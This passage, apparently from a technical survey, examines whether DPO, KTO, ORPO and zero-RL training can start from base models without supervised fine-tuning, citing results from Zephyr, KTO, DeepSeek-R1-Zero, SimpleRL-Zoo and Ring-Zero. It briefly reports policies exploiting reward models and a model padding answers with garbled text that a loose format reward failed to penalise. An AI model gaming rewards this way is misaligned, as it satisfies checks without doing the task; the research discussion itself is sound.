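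*General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, a position paper, proposes training a model to reason by reinforcement learning from scratch, as some game-playing systems are trained, instead of by next-token prediction. The model would start with a series of synthetic tasks and later transfer what it had learned to natural language. The sampling argument doesn't rule this out. If a task uses ten symbols and has two-symbol answers, a random network gets one attempt in a hundred right, and learning easy tasks can prepare it for harder ones. However, the proposal is about reasoning and leaves knowledge to a separate memory and retrieval system. It doesn't offer a way to learn people's preferences about prose without first learning to write it.

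Another paper, *RLP* (2025), applied reinforcement to a model that had already been through pre-training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, although its title describes reinforcement as a "pretraining objective". The method rewards useful reasoning on ordinary text, and it raised the model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%. Developers can also use preference signals during pre-training itself, but the model still learns mostly from predicting text.

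The claim that sampling makes training alignment from random weights impractical is much stronger, provided the only signal is a judgement of a whole response. Even a ten-token answer is too long for the model to find by chance, and most useful answers are longer. Rewards for partial progress could reduce the number of attempts enormously, but somebody would have to design rewards that lead from random tokens to words, then to sentences, then to sensible advice. Next-token prediction teaches the model most of this using text that people have already written.

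Even if someone designed such rewards, training from random weights would be wasteful, because nearly everything the network had to learn would be the same whatever preferences the developers had in mind. The Olmo 3 team trained one base model and started three branches from it, and a developer who wants a more cautious assistant can go back to the same checkpoint. Without a checkpoint, the network would have to learn language again every time the developers changed their preferences.

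DPO makes the waste easy to see. It needs no sampling, so its gradient doesn't vanish at random weights. For one pair, the first update follows

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

The first term would teach the network to write like the preferred response, and the second would teach it not to write like the rejected one. In a typical pair, both responses are fluent English, so the two terms push in opposite directions on much of what the responses share, such as common words and ordinary grammar. That leaves mostly the difference between a better answer and a worse one, which is of little use to a network that can't yet write either. This objection is much weaker when DPO starts from a base model, which can already write both.

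## Preference optimisation started directly from a base model

A base model can write a decent answer to many questions, even if it often writes something else, so it is a much better starting point for DPO than random weights. DPO also learns from fixed pairs of responses, so training doesn't depend on the model sampling a good response itself. A developer with a base model and a set of ranked responses might therefore hope to skip SFT. Several groups have tried this, and some got a much worse model than with SFT, while others saw no real difference.

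### An answer followed by empty turns

The best-known failure comes from a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *ZEPHYR*, built a chat model from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best base model of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated. For preferences they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four responses each from various models, all rated by GPT-4. They paired the top-rated response with one of the other three, picked at random. Then they trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass over the data at each stage:

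| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the top UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

For MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval figure is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to one from DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that LIMA's testers also used for comparison.

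Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without SFT, models are "not able to learn at all from feedback and perform terribly". The scores support the claim about poor performance, but they can't establish whether the model learned from feedback, because the table has no row for untuned Mistral 7B. A score of 4.76 could be an improvement on the base model or a decline.

A sample in their appendix suggests a narrower problem. The user asks what position a runner is in after overtaking the second person in a race. The DPO-only model answers correctly, in the same two sentences as the model that went through both stages. It then prints the markers for the system, user and assistant turns over and over, with nothing between them. It gets the follow-up question wrong and prints the markers again. The team describe this as a struggle to learn the chat template. Cutting the output at the first stray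 marker would have left a clean answer to the first question, but the team don't report how much this would have raised the scores.

The comparison also changes more than one thing at a time, because the three models with SFT had trained on 200,000 dialogues that were not used for the DPO-only model. The learning rate may matter as well. The team give a peak rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, a fortieth of their SFT rate. That is reasonable for adjusting a model that already behaves like an assistant, but a base model needs to change more.

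After SFT, a single pass of DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench, while the difference on AlpacaEval was well within the margin of error. So SFT accounts for most of the gap between the first and last rows. DPO helped more when it ran longer. The released Zephyr, which had one pass of SFT and three of DPO, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

### What both responses have in common

A preference pair can hardly teach the skills missing in the race example. DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between two responses, relative to the reference model. A skill that both responses show equally well, such as stopping at the right place, contributes little to that gap.

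If the base model gives the marker that ends the assistant's turn a probability of 0.001 after any answer, every SFT example pushes the marker's raw score up by 0.999. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the first update on a pair pushes the score up by about 0.05 at the end of the preferred response and down by about 0.05 at the end of the rejected one. That leaves almost no net push towards stopping at the end of an answer. The two pushes don't cancel exactly, because one comes after a better answer than the other, so the model could learn to stop only after good answers.

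For the same reason, DPO does little to make a base model more likely to answer a question than to continue the text. In most pairs both responses try to answer, and no pair contrasts an answer with a list of further questions. Mistral 7B answered the race question anyway, probably because the chat template made a reply the most likely continuation, much as a plain Markdown template did for the base models in Lin and colleagues' tests. Feng and colleagues make the related point that when two responses have nearly identical wording, making the rejected one less likely partly undoes the training that makes the preferred one more likely.

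It also matters that Tunstall and colleagues built their pairs from other models' responses, with none sampled from the model they were about to train. Their DPO-only model produced a run of empty turns, which presumably appears in none of the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model would produce such text during training and a scorer could mark it down, but DPO on fixed pairs doesn't score the model's own output. Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the preferred responses first to reduce this kind of mismatch.

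### Runaway length, and learning from single responses

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also reports runaway output when DPO is run without SFT. The responses became much longer, and the models rambled and made up entire conversations. The researchers trained Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and four Pythia models with between 1.4 and 12 billion, on a mix of three public feedback datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the ones that SFT would have taught it to copy.

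Part of this is probably the same failure to stop, since a base model that reaches the end of an answer in a transcript tends to carry on with the next speaker. DPO may also lengthen responses directly, because it sums the log-ratios of a response's tokens without dividing by length. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100. Making every token in both responses 1% more likely adds about 3 nats to the first sum and 1 to the second, so the gap grows by about 2 nats, though the model has learned nothing about why people preferred the first response. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't test which of these causes matters more.

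Their own method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), doesn't need pairs. Each training example is a single response marked good or bad. Let

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

be the change in a response's log-probability since training began. KTO maximises the average of

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad,} \end{cases}$$

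where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad responses count. The name comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Here the reference point is $z_0$, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by matching each prompt with a response to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios.

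The reference point $z_0$ discourages changes that make responses more likely indiscriminately. If the model makes a good response more likely by making all long, chatty text more likely, the mismatched responses become more likely too, so $z_0$ rises along with $r_\theta$ and the value barely changes. To increase the value, the model has to raise the probability of the good response by more than it raises the probability of unrelated ones.

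KTO alone matched SFT followed by KTO on the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models. It was the only method in the study that performed as well without SFT. KTO alone also beat DPO alone on all three Llama models, although the difference at 13 billion parameters wasn't statistically significant. On the Pythia models, the two didn't differ significantly.

The researchers suggest that KTO works better because it leaves the average response length roughly unchanged. That seems plausible, but KTO doesn't obviously train a model to end its responses. With equal numbers of good and bad responses and equal weights, the first updates raise and lower the end marker's probability about equally, as in DPO. KTO's advantage may be only that it doesn't make a tolerable base model worse. Giving good responses more weight would raise the end marker's probability overall, but the researchers kept the weights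 equal unless they stated otherwise.

These models also lost less information by skipping SFT than Mistral 7B did in the Zephyr test. Ethayarajh and colleagues used some of the preferred responses from the feedback data as their SFT examples, so a model that went straight to KTO could still learn from those responses.

A later version of the paper adds results for Llama-3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback. KTO alone scored 11.25 on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length, against 10.59 for SFT followed by KTO. The two were level on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and KTO alone was about two points behind on GSM8K. These gaps are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The same table includes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was already instruction-tuned, so its results don't show what happens when a base model skips SFT. On that model, KTO alone scored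 16.63, against 13.01 for SFT plus KTO.

### The base model as a reference

In DPO, leaving out SFT also means that the base model serves as the reference. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this can override what most people want. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the people who compare responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ prefer $y_a$, and the rest prefer $y_b$. The DPO loss for this prompt is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_a \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_b \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}.$$

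If 60% prefer $y_a$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor on the right is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The fully trained model will still favour $y_b$ if the reference model made it more than 58 times as likely as $y_a$. For two responses of 200 tokens, that requires an average advantage of just over 2% per token. A base model could easily give one response that advantage because the response reads more like a web page. In the same situation, the best KTO policy always gives the majority's choice if good and bad responses have equal weight.

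The theorem applies when people disagree about which response is better, and it describes the end of training. An SFT model can also strongly prefer the less popular response. So the theorem is a reason to worry about an unaligned reference model, but it doesn't explain the rambling.

Mathematics provides more direct evidence. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran DPO on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and read 50 of its answers to GSM8K problems. Before DPO, the model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the system message asked for numbered steps in a set format. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it showed more working but still didn't follow the format properly, and its accuracy had hardly improved. The researchers think this is because step-by-step answers are far from what the reference model would write, and DPO penalises that distance. Lowering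 $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, raised the scores only slightly, which suggests that the penalty is only part of the problem.

For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a higher $\beta$ for small models that skip SFT than for large models that have been through it, so a low $\beta$ may not always be best without SFT.

### Putting both stages into one loss

If preference pairs teach a model too little about answering and stopping, one remedy is to add the SFT loss to the preference loss and train on both at once. Odds ratio preference optimisation, or ORPO, does this. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the response's probability after correcting for length, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The loss for one pair is

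$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The first term is SFT on the preferred response. It raises the probability of every token in that response, including the end marker, and the rejected response does not offset this because it isn't part of the term. The second term widens the gap between the two responses, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. ORPO has no reference model, and *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares the parts of many preference methods, treats the SFT term as the regulariser instead. ORPO therefore still includes SFT, but not as a separate stage.

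The second term compares odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead of probabilities. *ORPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, argues that a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected response too severely in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task. Suppose the preferred response has $p = 0.6$ and training aims for a log-ratio of 2. The rejected response then has to fall to 0.08 if the ratio uses probabilities, but only to 0.17 if it uses odds. The milder target matters because a rejected response is usually still fluent English, which the model shouldn't unlearn.

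Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether merging the stages works as well as running them in order. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and took both the SFT examples and the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, so that SFT brought in no extra dataset. The scores are for the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval:

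| Starting checkpoint | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | SFT only | 6.7 |
| Base model | ORPO, both terms | 14.8 |
| SFT model | ORPO, both terms | 13.4 |
| SFT model | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4 |

ORPO from the base model did more than twice as well as SFT alone, so a base model can learn from preferences when the loss also teaches it to answer. But running the stages in order did much better still. In the third row, starting from the SFT model brought no benefit when the SFT term stayed in the loss. The paper shows that the preference term already contains $-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, so the extra term may put too much weight on copying the preferred response. The paper doesn't report a run from the base model with only the preference term, which would have isolated the effect of the starting checkpoint.

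Starting from the base model, ORPO did best at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, the highest tried in that setting. After SFT, the preference term did best at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the same peak rate that Tunstall and colleagues give for DPO. ORPO isn't DPO, but the difference between these rates adds to the suspicion that the DPO-only Zephyr's learning rate was too low for it to learn much.

With Llama-3 8B, KTO scored about 11 on this kind of test with or without SFT, whereas DPO after SFT scored 23.4 here on a slightly newer version of the model. The two studies used different settings, so the comparison is loose. Still, a method can do as well without SFT as with it and fall short of the best available result.

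### How much SFT is enough

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, then applied eight preference methods to each checkpoint and to the untouched base model. All eight methods did better with SFT, and 5 to 10% of the data, roughly 10,000 to 21,000 dialogues, was enough to reach at least 95% of the full set's score. With less data than that, DPO and a closely related method, both of which use a reference model, held up better than most methods without one.

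A fixed data budget is a stricter test, because every SFT example takes the place of a preference pair. Raghavendra and colleagues compared budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples on summarising, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, using Llama and Qwen2.5 base models. Below 1,000 examples, using only SFT data worked best. With larger budgets, using mostly preference data was better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

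The trend did not hold when the SFT share was zero. Without SFT, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama eventually got better at summaries and at following instructions, which the researchers regard as matters of style, but made only modest progress in mathematics. They call this the cold-start problem. Putting less than a tenth of the budget into SFT raised scores on tests like GSM8K by 15 to 20%. The researchers also read 50 answers and found that this small amount of SFT fixed the format.

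Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same pattern with KTO, which seems to contradict the finding that KTO can work without SFT. Different prompts probably explain much of this. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B eight worked problems before each GSM8K question. Those examples show the model how to lay out its steps, which is what the small amount of SFT taught in the other study. Raghavendra and colleagues gave no examples, so a model that hadn't learned the format from training had only the system message to guide it.

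The exact percentages from these experiments may not carry over to other models. The models in *Balancing the Budget* all have fewer than 10 billion parameters, the researchers used LoRA instead of training the whole network, and GPT-4o wrote the mathematics data for both stages. The cold-start problem itself does not look like an artefact of these choices, since two groups using different data found that a little SFT helped.

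### When a base model can skip SFT

The clearest case of DPO working without SFT comes from a task where the two methods do nearly the same thing. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and DPO after nine passes of SFT 90.05%. They ran each version only once, so these differences may be noise.

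In their preference pairs, the correct label is the preferred response and the wrong label is the rejected one. The loss they give also leaves out the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\log p_w - \log p_l)\big).$$

Since there are only two labels, $p_w + p_l = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, the expression reduces to $-\log p_w$, which is the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$, which changes the size of the updates but still rewards only the correct label. They recognise that the two signals are nearly the same. The model also never has to stop or use a template, because an added layer outputs only the two label scores. They also tried open-ended writing, with Shakespeare's sonnets, but not with DPO alone. Their result is therefore very weak evidence about training a chat assistant.

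The next result is stronger evidence against the claim that base models can't learn at all from feedback, because it involves the same base model. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and describe no SFT stage for these runs. Before training, GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to the SFT targets 52.5% of the time. This rose to 60.0% after DPO and 65.2% after KTO, each with an interval of about 3.7 points either way. Mistral's own instruction-tuned version scored 62.1%. Mistral 7B therefore apparently improved with DPO alone, but GPT-4 already rated its answers about as good as the targets before training, so it had fairly little to learn about how to answer a prompt.

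Zephyr's DPO-only model probably failed at formatting instead. It had to use a particular chat template and end its turn correctly, which it could barely learn from the preference pairs, and the judge saw everything it printed after the point where it should have stopped. A base model that answers well in one format can appear incapable in another. The mathematics results also fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B is newer and stronger than Mistral 7B, yet without worked examples it often gave one-word answers, and preference training alone didn't properly teach it the format.

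It is harder to establish what a starting model was trained on than what it can do. Mistral never published its training data, and neither the Zephyr nor the KTO paper examines how many instructions or conversations were in its base models' pre-training data. The larger Llama models may not have needed SFT because they were trained on more useful examples, because they made better use of them, or because KTO is gentler than DPO. Only the last explanation has some support from a direct comparison, since the same models did need SFT with DPO.

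All of these tests used base models from 2024 or earlier. The K2 Team now includes transcripts formatted in the model's own chat template in its mid-training data, so checkpoints from that stage should already be able to end a turn. DPO might well work on such a checkpoint without an SFT stage, but the model would have learned to end turns by predicting example conversations, as it would in SFT.

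## Reinforcement learning started directly from a base model

Unlike DPO on fixed pairs, reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs, including empty turns. Reinforcement learning that starts from a base model, with no SFT stage, is called zero RL. The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is also the main counterexample to the rule that SFT has to come first.

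### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token) that was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They put each question into a short plain-text template describing a conversation in which an assistant first reasons about the user's question and then answers it, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The template ends where the assistant would start to write. It partly replaces SFT, because it makes an answer the most likely continuation.

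The reward came from two automatic checks, weighted equally. One compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran a program against test cases. The other checked that the response used the tags. Neither assessed the quality of the reasoning. The team avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in long training runs.

Each GRPO step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and training lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

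The KL penalty in standard RLHF uses a fixed reference model. DeepSeek instead replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, about 25 times in total, so the penalty limited how fast the policy moved but didn't tie it to the base model. This matters a good deal when the starting point is poor. In the earlier worked example, training from the base model with $\beta = 0.5$ raised the probability of a good answer only from 1% to 7%. If the trained model becomes the new reference and training runs to completion again, the odds grow by another factor of 7.39, which raises the probability to 36%. A third round raises it to 80% and a fourth to 97%.

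R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages in its pre-training data. The reward did not penalize either problem. R1-Zero was also worse than its base model at following instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a response meets explicit requirements, the base model scored 58.6 and R1-Zero scored 46.6. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model with the usual SFT and reinforcement learning, scored 86.1.

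### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek's remedy was a second model, R1, which restored the SFT stage. For a "cold start", the team sampled R1-Zero's responses to thousands of questions and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational first-person style, a language model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. After SFT on this data, the model went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. A larger round of SFT then added writing and other general tasks, and a last round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

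| Checkpoint | Most recent stage | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
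| R1 | Reinforcement learning with preferences | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

Training on a few thousand examples made the model much better at following instructions, but its AIME score was 19 points below R1-Zero's, and it took the remaining training stages to close that gap. R1-Zero still outscored the final R1 on some tests, including a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%).

Both SFT stages started from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from a reinforcement-learning checkpoint, so R1's weights do not derive from those of R1-Zero, Dev1 or Dev2. The earlier models contributed text, which was filtered, tidied up and used as SFT data. Zero RL therefore served mainly to produce demonstrations that nobody had to write from scratch. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, more than twice the 41,000 for R1 itself.

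### Why it worked

The tasks had answers that a program could check, and the base model already got some of them right. If all the problems are equally hard, a success rate of 15.6% gives a group of 16 attempts about a 93% chance of containing a right answer, so most groups would give GRPO something to learn from at the first step. Guo and colleagues credit the pre-training data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code. They say they added no synthetic data on purpose, but that some of the web pages they collected contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

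DeepSeek's early attempts lacked that head start. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and fell into repetition as their responses got longer. The team switched to models with at least 32 billion parameters and advises others to do the same. But size can't be the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, the team applied zero RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the instruction-tuned version of the same model got 7.9%.

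### What base models can do beforehand

If a base model already answers questions well, zero RL will look more powerful than it is. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate of the six, but its rate rose when the researchers used the R1 template.

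They also tested two of the Qwen2.5 mathematics models with different prompts. These are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |

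On the MATH-500 benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 69.0% of the problems when given only the question and none when the question was placed in the R1 template. If zero RL started with that template, accuracy would rise from zero, and much of the rise would come from the model recovering abilities it already had. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pre-trained on questions joined to their answers, because the developers are known to have used chat data in pre-training the mathematics models. If so, a Qwen2.5 model has already been trained on SFT data, even when zero RL skips the SFT stage. Most early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5.

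DeepSeek-V3-Base is a fairer test because it behaved most like a plain text predictor. Even so, it sometimes wrote "Aha!" or "Wait, I'm overthinking" and went back over its work. Guo and colleagues had presented a similar passage from R1-Zero as an "aha moment" that emerged in training. Reinforcement learning made such passages more common, but Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

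Responses can also get longer without containing more reasoning. The usual form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 100 tokens, and the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with another that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Wrong answers stopped getting longer, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs.

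### Ten base models, with and without SFT

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied one recipe to ten base models, four of them from outside the Qwen family. They used about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH for each, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. All ten improved. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for half of them:

| Base model | Before | After |
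|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 5.3% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9% | 61.9% |

Mistral 7B's results are weak support for the method. About two-thirds of its gain came from GSM8K, the easiest of the benchmarks, and many of its responses turned into multilingual gibberish that ran on to the length limit. The change in Mistral Small 24B looks more like learning to reason. The share of its responses that checked a result or backed out of a dead end rose from almost nothing to about half. That share hardly changed for Qwen2.5 7B and 32B because they did these things from the start.

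The recipe needed problems whose difficulty suited the model. On the hardest third of the data, Mistral 7B earned so little reward that training collapsed, while Qwen2.5 7B did best on those problems. A strict format rule also hurt training. When any response without a boxed answer received a reward of −1, training pushed Llama 3.1 8B toward the format, and it never learned to get the answers right because many of its correct attempts were penalized.

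They also fine-tuned Mistral Small 24B on roughly 15,000 short, high-quality solutions and started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints at 100 and 500 steps of this supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both runs began well ahead of the run from the base model but finished behind it, and the longer SFT had run, the lower the final accuracy. The SFT models also verified their work less often. A general SFT dataset gave a similar result.

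SFT does not always hinder later reinforcement learning. In this case, the SFT solutions were short and went straight to the answer, so the model learned to write that way and had less variety left for reinforcement learning to select from. The studies of over-trained SFT checkpoints found a similar loss of variety. By contrast, DeepSeek's cold-start examples were long and often reconsidered earlier steps, and the reinforcement learning that followed them raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%.

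Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good examples can beat zero RL. Guo and colleagues ran zero RL on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps and got 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. SFT alone on R1's responses brought the same base model to 72.6%. Producing those responses required reinforcement learning, so the result supports doing the compute-heavy exploration once, in a large model, and then training smaller models on its responses.

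SFT still helps when the starting model can't find the desired behaviour by itself. *DriveJudge* (2026) trained a vision-language model to rank the routes of self-driving cars as people would. Reward kept rising when reinforcement learning started from an SFT checkpoint, but levelled off early and at a much lower level when it started from the "zero-shot" model. Zero-shot only means that the model had no training on this task, so it may not have been a base model. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern on NarrativeQA.

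### Zero RL in 2026

The K2 Team's largest and smallest models also go straight from mid-training to reinforcement learning, without SFT. But by then they have already been trained on the chat template, so they are not base models in the sense that DeepSeek-V3-Base is.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active at a time, and trained it only on mathematics. After the first stage, it scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME. A 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 65.3%, even with more steps.

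They also had to solve the stopping problem. In tests on the smaller model, a loose format rule let it add endless garbled text after its answer without losing any reward. The researchers then required an end-of-text token straight after the answer, and the garbled text disappeared. DPO on fixed pairs could hardly have taught the model to stop there. This result is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' trouble with format rewards, because such a rule only helps a model that can already satisfy it some of the time.

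"Zero" here means that no person wrote any of the reasoning, though the full chain does include SFT. After the first stage, Tang and colleagues collected the model's shortest correct solutions, had it cut the redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. As with R1, they reused the first run's text but not its weights. The fine-tuning brought the AIME score to 88.1%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning brought it to 92.5%, compared with about 98% for the best commercial models in the paper's comparison. A language model judged the final model's reasoning more readable than that of four other models, so starting from a base model does not have to produce R1-Zero's unreadable style.

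### New ability or sharper use of the old

People disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Sceptics, including Yue and colleagues (2025), argue that it only sharpens the distribution, making the model more reliably give answers it already gave occasionally. Tang and colleagues set out to test Yue and colleagues' argument. The usual test is Pass@k with a large $k$. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts, training has only added reliability.

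Zeng and colleagues found that zero RL improved Mistral Small 24B's scores on two competitions by between 13 and 30 points at every $k$ they tried, up to 128. They take this as strong evidence that training did more than rerank answers the model could already produce. Tang and colleagues tested up to 1,024 attempts and found that Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while Pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that training starts with a phase of discovery, followed by a longer phase of sharpening.

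I find the two-phase description believable, but Pass@k can't settle the question because it doesn't distinguish impossible solutions from rare ones. Suppose the base model finds a certain solution once in 100,000 attempts. That solution has about a 1% chance of showing up in 1,024 tries, so it will probably look like something the model can't do. If training raises the rate to one in a hundred, Pass@1024 for that problem rises to practically 100%. The same results could be described as either discovery or sharpening. Tang and colleagues write that the early phase unlocks "dormant" abilities, and that reinforcement learning can't supply a mathematical idea missing from the pre-training data.

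The test also tends to underestimate the base model. Zeng and colleagues mention that base models often keep generating until they hit the length limit, so some of their failures have nothing to do with mathematics. And if a model's score can be 0% or 69% depending on the template, there is no single Pass@k to compare against.

Researchers can learn more by controlling what the base model was trained on. Guo and colleagues chose Qwen2-Math-7B for their small experiment because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first commercial reasoning model. It can't have acquired long reasoning from training on o1's output, so its improvement on AIME must have had another source. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B extra pre-training on mathematics and found that this raised the performance it could reach through later reinforcement learning. Both results fit the view that reinforcement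 learning can build long and useful chains of reasoning out of steps the model can already perform, and that pre-training and mid-training determine which steps those are. The zero-RL branch of Olmo 3 exists for experiments of this sort.

### From correct answers to preferences

Nearly all of this work rewards correct answers, but most of what people mean by alignment can't be checked against a correct answer. Preference training without instruction tuning is older than InstructGPT. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 against reward models built from people's comparisons (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make it continue a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. A base model already continues text, so this task avoided the difficulty that SFT normally deals with. With 60,000 comparisons of summaries,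 GPT-2 learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article, which the labellers liked, possibly because they were judging by simple rules of thumb.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, tried something closer to an assistant's work, which was creative writing with Qwen3-32B-Base and no SFT. They first trained a judge. It reads two responses, writes down some criteria and a critique, and gives each response a score from 0 to 10. Because they had about 10,000 pairs for which the preferred response was known, they could train the judge itself by reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, 1 if it scored the preferred response higher and −1 if it scored it lower. (The full reward also covered format and the size of the gap.)

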